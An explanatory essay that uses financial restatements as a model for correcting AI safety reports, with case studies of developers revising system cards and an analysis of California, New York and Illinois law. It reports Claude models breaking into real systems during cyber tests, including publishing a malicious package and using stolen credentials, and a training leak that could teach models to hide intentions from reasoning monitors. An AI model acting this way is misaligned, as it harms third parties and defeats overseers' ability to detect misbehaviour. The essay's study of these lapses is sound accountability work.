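# Financial restatements as a model for correcting AI safety reports

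## What a restatement is and what an AI safety report contains

A financial restatement is the correction of an error in financial statements that a company has already published. In the United States, a listed company that finds a serious error in its accounts must tell investors to stop relying on them, then correct and republish them. Sometimes it must also take back part of its executives' pay. AI companies publish safety reports on the risks of their models, and governments, customers and the public rely on these reports. Some have proved wrong or incomplete. Accountants and securities regulators have spent decades working out how a company should correct a document that other people have already acted on, so their procedure is a natural starting point for correcting safety reports.

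### Who makes the accounts and who uses them

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, certify them every quarter and every year, and file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditors Strengthen Capital Markets* (2021), the law also requires managers to maintain internal controls over financial reporting, which are the company's checks for catching mistakes before publication, and to assess periodically whether those controls work.

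An outside audit firm then examines the annual statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. The auditor deals with the company's management every day, but its main duty lies elsewhere. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the current US standard on auditors' general responsibilities, an auditor has a "fundamental obligation to protect investors" that goes beyond its relationship with the company. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up to oversee auditors.)

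Investors use financial statements to decide what a share is worth. Lenders use them to check that a borrower is keeping to the terms of a loan, and boards use them to work out bonuses. They all act on the figures soon after publication, so an error does harm before anyone finds it. Someone who buys shares because a company reported growing profits has paid too much if the profits were overstated, and a later correction does not by itself return the money. Correcting the error quickly can stop more people from overpaying. In 2004 the SEC gave a second reason for speed, that people with access to important information can misuse it while it stays inside a company.

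Old figures also stay in use. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022), a statement on behalf of the SEC's accounting staff, points out that investors compare several years of accounts to see trends. An error in a past year therefore distorts investors' view of the current year.

### Three ways to correct an error

US accounting standards define an error as a mathematical mistake, a misapplication of the accounting rules, or an oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared the statements. A figure that later events made obsolete is not an error. Ideagen Audit Analytics' *Understanding restatement types*, a guide to a commercial database of restatements, therefore excludes revisions that follow from a merger, a stock split, a new accounting standard or an adjusted estimate. An error counts whether or not it was intentional, and the database includes both frauds and clerical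 mistakes.

How a company corrects an error depends on whether the error is material and, if so, to which year's accounts. Roughly, an error is material if a reasonable reader would probably consider it when making a decision.

- **Big R restatement.** The error was material to the earlier statements. The company files a non-reliance notice, a public warning that readers should no longer rely on those statements, and then corrects and reissues them.
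- **Little r restatement.** The error was not material to the earlier statements, but it would be material to the current ones if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once. The company revises the past figures in its next regular report and generally files no separate warning.
- **Out-of-period adjustment.** The error is too small to matter in either place. The company puts it right in the current year's figures and leaves the past ones as they are. Accountants do not count this as a restatement.

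The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) gives an example of a little r restatement. A company overstates an expense by $20 a year and discovers this in the fifth year, when its books show a liability that is $100 too high. Removing the whole amount in year five would raise that year's income by $100, of which $80 belongs to years one to four. That $80 would materially distort year five, even though the $20 error was immaterial in each year. The company therefore has to correct the earlier years' accounts, although nobody reading them was seriously misled.

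The table puts the SEC's case between two invented ones, for a company whose true profit is $1,000 a year.

| Error per year | Part belonging to years 1–4 | Material to an earlier year? | Material to year 5 if corrected there? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $8 | No | No | Out-of-period adjustment |
| $20 (SEC's case) | $80 | No | Yes | Little r restatement |
| $200 | $800 | Yes | Yes | Big R restatement |

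Real judgments of materiality are less mechanical than this, and size alone does not settle them.

### How the US system grew

Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in late 2001. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, and much of the present system comes from it. The Act created the PCAOB. Section 404 made management responsible for internal controls and for assessing them every year. According to the *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing*, companies worth $75 million or more must also include an auditor's report on those controls. Section 409 required companies to disclose material changes "on a rapid and current basis". The Act also contained an early clawback, the recovery of pay that an executive received on the basis of figures later corrected.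 It applied only to the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and only where the restatement resulted from misconduct.

The non-reliance notice came two years later. Companies use Form 8-K to report important events between their regular reports, but until 2004 the list of events was so short that a company could often wait until its next quarterly or annual filing to disclose one. The SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004) added eight items, including Item 4.02, which covers the conclusion that readers should no longer rely on earlier financial statements because of an error. The SEC first proposed a deadline of two business days for most items. Some commenters wanted as many as ten, and the SEC settled on four.

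The rule on recovering executive pay took much longer. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress ordered a broader clawback in the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015, reopened it for comment in 2021 and again in 2022, and adopted it that October. The rule applies to all executive officers of a listed company, whether or not they did anything wrong. It also covers little r restatements, although the 2015 proposal covered only Big R restatements. One reason for the change was a suspicion that companies were classing errors as immaterial to avoid the clawback. Munter reported that little r restatements had grown from about 35 percent of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76 percent in 2020, although some people attribute that shift to better controls and audits.

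The last major piece of the system came twenty years after the scandals, and the system is peculiarly American. European companies also reissue accounts that contained material errors, but less often, and Ideagen Audit Analytics knows of no European filing that corresponds to Item 4.02.

### What a safety report contains

A safety report is any document in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Other kinds include risk reports and the transparency reports that some laws require.

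A safety report usually builds on a second document, the frontier AI framework, in which the developer publishes its rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

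The framework plays roughly the same role for a safety report as accounting standards do for a set of accounts. The comparison is imperfect because US companies share one set of accounting standards, whereas each developer writes its own framework, and the frameworks differ in kind. METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Two developers could therefore get the same test result and properly report different conclusions.

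Most safety reports have four kinds of content, and an example shows how they relate. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can carry out cyberattacks, and the model completes 12 of 100 tasks.

That score is an **evaluation result**. Evaluation results take many forms. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with biological tasks, tested whether it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Outside researchers use such results the most, because they want to compare models and follow trends across them.

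The next category is **statements about how the developer trained and tested the model**. They include which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) the testers used, what tools they gave it, how many attempts it had, and whether the training data contained any test questions. Few people read this part, but specialists in government and at testing organisations need it to interpret the 12. If the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, 12 is a minimum and the true figure could be far higher.

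The developer draws a **risk conclusion** from these. In the invented case, it concludes that the model is below the framework's threshold for cyberattacks. Officials, journalists and the public mostly rely on this conclusion because they cannot easily check what it is based on. The developer then makes a **release decision**, which includes the safeguards it thinks the model needs. Customers rely on that decision when they build the model into their own products.

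Suppose a faulty tool made the model fail tasks it could do, and the correct score was 45 rather than 12. The conclusion may then be wrong, and so may the release decision, much as a wrong expense makes the profit figure wrong and then the bonus based on it. A mistake in the second part is harder to notice. The score of 12 might be correct for the checkpoint the testers used, while the developer released a later, more capable one. The report would then be misleading even though every number in it was accurate.

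AI safety reports differ from company accounts in two further ways: they have weaker oversight, and they affect people who never chose the risk. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had some provision for accountability, but an intention to arrange oversight is much weaker than an auditor's signed opinion. An investor who loses money on false accounts chose to buy the shares, whereas the victim of a cyberattack that a model made easier may never have heard of the model.

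### Correcting the report and correcting the model

A developer that discovers a problem may need to change the model, correct what the report told readers, or both. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) covers changes to the model or to who can use it. It describes five things a developer can do once a model is in use: block certain users, limit how often people can use it, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down.

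In one of their hypothetical cases, a model needs correcting but its safety report may not. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests. This makes a new kind of automated agent practical, and someone uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for most customers. The original safety report could have been entirely accurate, because the danger came from a change made after publication. In that case, there would be no error to restate under the accounting definition.

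A report can also need correcting when the model does not, as when a developer copies a score into a table incorrectly. A problem arises when a developer quietly repairs a model but leaves the old report in place. New users are safer, but people who relied on the earlier conclusion still don't know it was false, and neither do researchers who used the same test on other models.

A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, but it can still tell those people that the safety report was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models that a developer runs on its own systems, because restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can download a model.

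### The steps of a correction

A full correction of financial statements has six steps. A Big R restatement can involve all of them, while a little r restatement usually does not include the separate warning.

1. **Find.** Someone discovers a possible error. It may be the company's own staff, its auditor, a regulator or an outsider.
2. **Judge.** The company decides whether the earlier statements were wrong and whether the error is material, and its auditor evaluates that judgment.
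3. **Warn.** If readers should stop relying on the earlier statements, the company tells them so within four business days of reaching that conclusion, usually before it has the right figures.
4. **Reissue.** The company publishes corrected statements. For an annual report this often means an amended version of the whole filing.
5. **Impose consequences.** The company works out what its executives would have earned on the corrected figures and recovers the excess. Regulators and investors may bring cases of their own.
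6. **Check the system.** Management asks why its controls did not catch the error. A material error is a sign of a material weakness, a fault in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected. Munter added that such a weakness can exist where no material error has yet occurred, so management has to consider what could have gone wrong as well as what did.

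## How AI developers correct their safety reports now

AI developers have no common procedure for correcting a safety report. Beyond what a few recent laws require, each company decides what to correct, where to put the correction and whether to point it out. A correction may appear in a dated note inside the original document or in a report on a different model, or readers may be able to find it only by comparing archived copies of a web page.

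### Anthropic's changelogs

Anthropic prints a dated changelog at the front of its system cards and risk reports, and the most detailed entries concern test scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 83.97% on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web. On 6 March, about a month after publication, Anthropic lowered the score to 83.73% because a better program for detecting cheating had found three more questions that the model solved in an unintended way. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the test, and noted that it had rechecked only the best-scoring setup.

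Anthropic was more thorough with the multi-agent version of the test. It found 11 suspect answers, blocked the web pages that leaked solutions and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. On the same day, Anthropic made similar changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Nine more bad answers lowered that model's main BrowseComp score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and its multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

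Because Anthropic published the counts as well as the scores, outsiders can check the arithmetic. Nine answers moved Sonnet's main score by 0.71 points, so each question is worth about 0.08 points. Both Opus corrections fit that figure, but Sonnet's multi-agent correction doesn't quite fit. Anthropic wrote that the model kept five of 11 suspect answers, which means it lost six, but the score fell by 0.55 points, which corresponds to seven. The discrepancy is trivial, but nobody could have spotted it if Anthropic had only replaced the old score with the new one.

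Other entries correct statements about how Anthropic trained a model. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Some puzzles are public, and the organisers withhold others so that developers can't train on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. In an entry dated 24 November 2025, the month of publication, Anthropic corrected this to say that it had reshuffled the public training and public test puzzles together and trained on the result.

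Anthropic also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with a chart of scores on the held-back puzzles, which the model had not trained on. The old scores may therefore have included correct answers to puzzles that the model had already seen.

One strange entry corrects the wording of a promise. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for "all future frontier AI models that clearly exceed Claude Opus 4.5's capabilities". The Opus 4.6 card repeated the promise without the word "frontier", which made it broader. Anthropic restored the word on 10 February 2026, explaining that it wanted to mirror the original commitment accurately. The corrected sentence still doesn't match the original, because it leaves out "clearly".

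One word could have made a practical difference within days. On 17 February Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, which it said was not a frontier model. It gave the model a short sabotage analysis instead of a full report because, it said, Sonnet 4.6 did not exceed Opus 4.6 in any ability relevant to sabotage. Under the broader wording, Anthropic would have had to ask whether Sonnet 4.6 exceeded Opus 4.5, and those two models were close. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%.

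In April 2026 Anthropic corrected a claim about how much of a monitoring system it had tested. On 7 April it had published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on whether Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model offered only to selected customers, might take harmful actions of its own accord. Part of Anthropic's case was that it watches for cheating during training and had red-teamed the monitoring system, meaning that its staff deliberately looked for cheating the system would miss. Three days later Anthropic clarified that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of the system.

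In the corrected section, Anthropic still concludes that the monitoring as a whole gave "strong (though not perfect)" visibility of cheating. It does not explain in the changelog why a test of one component is enough to support that conclusion, and readers can't tell whether the omitted parts were important.

On the same day, Anthropic narrowed a more prominent claim in the introduction, about its prospects for keeping risk low as models improve. It limited its optimism to the kinds of failure it had already seen in Mythos Preview, and noted in the changelog that the passage does not cover all future alignment risks. (Alignment is the question of whether a model pursues the goals that its developers and users intend.) Anthropic described both changes as clarifications and did not reproduce the old sentences, so someone who has only the new version can't see how strong the old claims were.

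These changelogs are useful, but Anthropic arranges them by date and does not mark which entries are important. The correction about ARC-AGI-1 is just above a fix for the phrase "without or without". The reworded promise is listed under the same date as some new hyperlinks and a change of 0.1 points in another test score. A reader has to read every entry to find the few that might change a decision, and someone who saved the original PDF won't see any of the entries without downloading it again.

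### Errors disclosed in a report on another model

A changelog also helps only if the developer puts the correction in the right document. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a training error that affected models they had already released, but both published the disclosure outside those models' system cards.

Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. During reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts many tasks, and software called the reward code scores each attempt. If the reward code can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it is candid. Developers therefore try to keep the reward code from seeing the CoT.

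In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic did not know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. It then said in one sentence that the error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

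Opus 4.6 had been on the market for about two months by then, and Sonnet 4.6 for seven weeks. In the report's introduction, Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and called its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable future models. But a customer using Opus 4.6 had little reason to read section 5.2.3 of a report on a model that most customers could not buy. Anthropic added changelogs to the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards on 6 March, before the disclosure, and it is unclear whether it has since added a note to either card.

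Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI, responded with thanks and criticism. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* pointed out that Anthropic had already found a similar but much smaller leak in Opus 4.6's training and disclosed it in that model's system card. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. It guessed that a few hours of work, such as inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received, would have exposed the larger leak.

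The earlier disclosure also makes the omission worse, because readers of the Opus 4.6 card who learned of the small leak could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had checked the rest of the training. Redwood called the larger leak directly harmful because it left much less reason to trust that the model's written reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Redwood did not treat the lapse as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since Anthropic's case for the model's safety depended little on reading its reasoning. But it warned that similar lapses with more dangerous models could make a developer's safety assessments untrustworthy.

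In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake with several GPT-5 models. It had built a system to detect such errors automatically and, when it checked past training, found cases where an AI grader had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

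OpenAI also showed Redwood Research a draft before publication, which Anthropic had not done with its disclosure. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the first draft left out information the reviewer needed to judge its key claims. OpenAI then edited the post to answer the most important questions. The reviewer ended up mostly agreeing with OpenAI, and estimated that its evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about using the affected models.

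That evidence came from two checks. One found that seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores, and the other found that a measure of how well the models' reasoning revealed their behaviour had stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer objected that both checks could miss a weak effect. He thought there was about a 3% chance that the error had taught the models to stop mentioning signs of bad intentions, such as a wish for power. A weak effect might build up over enough training, but OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders could not work out how likely this was.

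The reviewer called the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to persuade. In finance, auditors roughly solve this problem because they can see a company's confidential records, whereas Redwood could use only what OpenAI was willing to share. Still, the exchange improved the disclosure before the public saw it.

It did not lead to a prompt correction of the original document. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March. By 4 June it had added notes dated 17 March and 24 April, but had not mentioned the grading error. The April note is in the chapter on whether people can rely on the model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, to which the error is obviously relevant. The note is also less informative than Anthropic's changelogs, because OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the section, not what had changed.

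### A changed conclusion about GPT-5

The same system card corrects the risk conclusion for an older model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached this level and was mainly preparing for later models. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology. It reported this in an appendix about GPT-5.4 mini, a small new model.

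OpenAI changed its mind because of a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a physical laboratory. Some had only the internet, while the others also had AI models from several companies, with GPT-5 added partway through. The main outcome was completing a series of tasks that modelled the construction of a virus, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

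This is good evidence that GPT-5 did not give novices a large advantage, but it is weaker than OpenAI's wording suggests. A pooled estimate put success with AI at about 1.42 times success without it. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success. OpenAI acknowledged that participants may have had weaker incentives than real attackers and that some didn't use all the models' features, but judged that neither limitation changed the conclusion.

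OpenAI also classed GPT-5.4 mini as below High, because its biology skills were similar to GPT-5's. That decision would have been much harder to justify without the revision to GPT-5's classification. But someone looking up GPT-5's risk level would be unlikely to check an appendix about a different model, published seven months later. The revision could also fairly be called a new estimate rather than the correction of an error, since the trial results did not exist when OpenAI made its original decision.

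Old test scores can change in a similar way. OpenAI warned in the card that its comparison figures for earlier models came from the latest versions of those models and might differ slightly from the figures it gave at launch. If a score differs, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or corrected the measurement.

### Unannounced edits to the GPT-6 Astra figures

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026 with a blog post full of test results. For the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that several numbers had changed without notice. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the copy from 2:23 p.m. It was 2% by 5:20 p.m., when most people could finally open the page, and 4.2% again the next day.

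The other figures moved in different directions. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 is a rival model from Anthropic.

| Figure | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, advanced mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
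| GPT-5.6 Sol, advanced mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of a hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. The spokesperson said the company had "made fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. That fits at least the change to Sol's hacking score, which OpenAI said it might restore to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

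This explanation doesn't account well for the hallucination rate, which fell by more than half and then returned to exactly where it started. OpenAI may have swapped in a different run and then switched back, but it didn't explain the change. Its explanation of the delay was also unreliable. OpenAI had published the post, withdrawn it and republished it. It first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally something it could not disclose but that was unrelated to the figures.

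Some of the edits helped other models, so they don't look like a simple attempt to favor Astra. The higher hacking score made Astra's predecessor look better, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that results often shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint and test settings are still changing. He wanted developers to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

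Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more suspicious. They said a company can very quickly rerun a test under different conditions until it gets a better number. They also criticised Astra's system card for giving barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether 2% or 4.2% was right. Anyone who read the page only on the first evening would have come away with a figure that OpenAI had dropped by the next day.

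### Anthropic's second account of its cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's largest correction changed its explanation of why Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026. In each test, the prompt said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation.

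In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. Anthropic now thought the models had leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It named two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

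The change matters most for Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later replayed parts of this episode with different evidence that the targets were real. Clearer evidence did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

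The new account was harsher in some respects but not all. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, though it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. Anthropic considered the behaviour more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated a problem this serious.

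Anthropic also corrected the number of incidents. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found a fourth break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, but nobody at the company had noticed it when Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card in February, so the card omitted it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

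Anthropic blamed the weak first account partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Trading some accuracy for speed seems reasonable here, because outsiders learned of the break-ins about six weeks before the fuller analysis was ready, and the July account was mostly right about what the models had done. Anthropic could have published those facts in July and left open the question of what the models believed.

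The follow-up also went further than the other corrections. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and confidential information. It also said it was setting up a regular process for reporting what it learns about its models after their system cards come out, with criteria for what to publish and when. This would partly fix the problem seen with the training error, which readers of the older cards learned about only from a report on another model.

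### Developers missing from the record

Anthropic appears in most of these cases, but that is weak evidence that it makes the most mistakes. It dates its changes and often prints the old figure next to the new one, so its corrections are easy to find. The Astra edits became public only because a website had archived several copies of the page on one afternoon.

According to Forlini, Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version of Llama 4, a 2025 model, instead of the public version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that Meta had "fudged" the results. If he was right, the original scores were for a model that the public could not use, and the admission came from a former employee instead of a corrected report.

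The table lists these cases by developer. None involves Google DeepMind or xAI, though either company may have had something to correct.

| Report | What the developer first stated | What was wrong or changed | Who found it | How long it stood | Where the correction appeared | Original amended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 card | Trained only on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles | Training data also drew on the public test puzzles | Not stated | Less than a month | Changelog | Yes |
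| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | Sabotage reports for all models exceeding Opus 4.5 | Promise covered only "frontier" models | Not stated | Days | Changelog | Yes, but "clearly" still missing |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | BrowseComp 83.97% | 83.73% | Anthropic | About a month | Changelog and blog post | Yes |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 card | BrowseComp 74.72% | 74.01% | Anthropic | 17 days | Changelog and blog post | Yes |
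| Anthropic, Mythos Preview risk report | Red-teamed the monitoring system | Tested one key component | Not stated | 3 days | Changelog | Yes |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards | No mention of the larger training error | Reward code had seen the models' reasoning | Not stated | About 2 months; 7 weeks | Mythos Preview risk report | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 incident report | Three incidents, closer to operational failures | Four incidents; biased reasoning and recklessness | Anthropic | About 6 weeks | New post | Unclear |
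| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking card | No mention of the training error | A grader had seen the model's reasoning | OpenAI | About 2 months | Blog post | Not by 4 June 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5's risk level | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution | Had not reached High | OpenAI, from an outside trial | About 7 months | Appendix on GPT-5.4 mini | Unclear |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch post | Hallucination rate 4.2% | Changed to 2%, then back to 4.2% | Fortune noticed the edits | Hours for the first change; about a day in all | Same web page | Yes, without notice |
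| Meta, Llama 4 results | Benchmark scores for the new model | Reports that they came from an internal version, which Meta denied | Not stated | Unclear | Later remarks by LeCun | Unclear |

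## What the law already requires when a safety report is wrong

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on AI safety reports, but none requires a developer to correct a report that was honest when published. All three laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith. European Union law comes closer to requiring corrections, although the corrected report goes mainly to a regulator. US securities law has included a duty to correct for decades, but that duty protects investors, not the wider public.

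### California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, to publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

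SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, so a developer that doesn't change its model afterward never has to publish a second report on it, even if the first was wrong. The rules for frontier AI frameworks are stricter. A large developer must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public may still never learn that a developer misapplied its framework.

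The ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers claims about following the framework. A false statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable, so an honest but careless statement is still a violation. A court would probably ask what checks the developer could have made. An argument like Redwood Research's complaint that a few hours of sampling would have exposed Anthropic's training error might matter here, if the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

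The exemption depends on the circumstances when the developer made the statement, so finding an error six months later does not make the original report unlawful. The exemption would not cover repeating the claim after finding the error, because the developer could no longer say it believed the claim. The statute doesn't settle whether a developer repeats the claim by leaving the old report on its website without saying anything new. A prosecutor could argue that the developer makes the statement afresh every day, and the developer would answer that it made the statement once, on the day of publication.

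Many errors fall outside the ban. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A wrong score for web browsing or hallucination would rarely concern such a risk. OpenAI's classification of GPT-5's biological risk clearly does, and Anthropic's claim about how much of its monitoring system it had red-teamed arguably does too.

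A prosecutor might have another way to penalise an honest mistake. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and the good-faith exemption covers only the ban on false statements. If a test gives a score of 45 and someone mistakenly types 12 into the report, the developer has arguably not published "the results of those assessments", as the law requires, and its good faith would be no defence. This argument would fail if a faulty tool had produced the 12, because the report would then accurately summarise a bad test.

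A large developer can also bind itself to correct its reports, because SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. If a framework promised corrections within ten days, that promise would be enforceable. But the law doesn't require such a promise, and developers have a reason to keep the binding document short. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and that its more detailed policy stayed voluntary.

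The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes the bill's author made to address opponents' concerns. The author lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed independent audits that were due to start in 2030, and added the exemption for good-faith statements.

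Developers don't have to correct their reports, even after a serious accident. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer later learns more, it "may file an amended report". The laws in New York and Illinois use the same words.

Whistleblower protection has a related gap. California protects safety staff who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An uncorrected honest error is probably not a violation, so to be protected, an employee who exposes one would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed such a danger.

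### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, leads to the same result. It has the same trigger for transparency reports, the same 30 days for changes to a framework and the same ban with the same exemption. Penalties are higher for repeat offenders, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), an article by three securities and technology lawyers, gives the amended Act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

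Illinois copied most of this too, including New York's penalties and 72-hour deadline, in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm (2026), describes an emerging patchwork. The first description fits corrections better, because the three laws have the same gap there.

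Illinois penalises failure to correct one kind of document, the disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file this statement with their business names, office addresses, main owners and contact details. A developer that files false information in it can owe $1,000 for every day it fails to correct it. The developer must also renew the statement whenever the information materially changes, but it has no such duty when a claim about bioweapons becomes outdated.

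The important new feature in Illinois is an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

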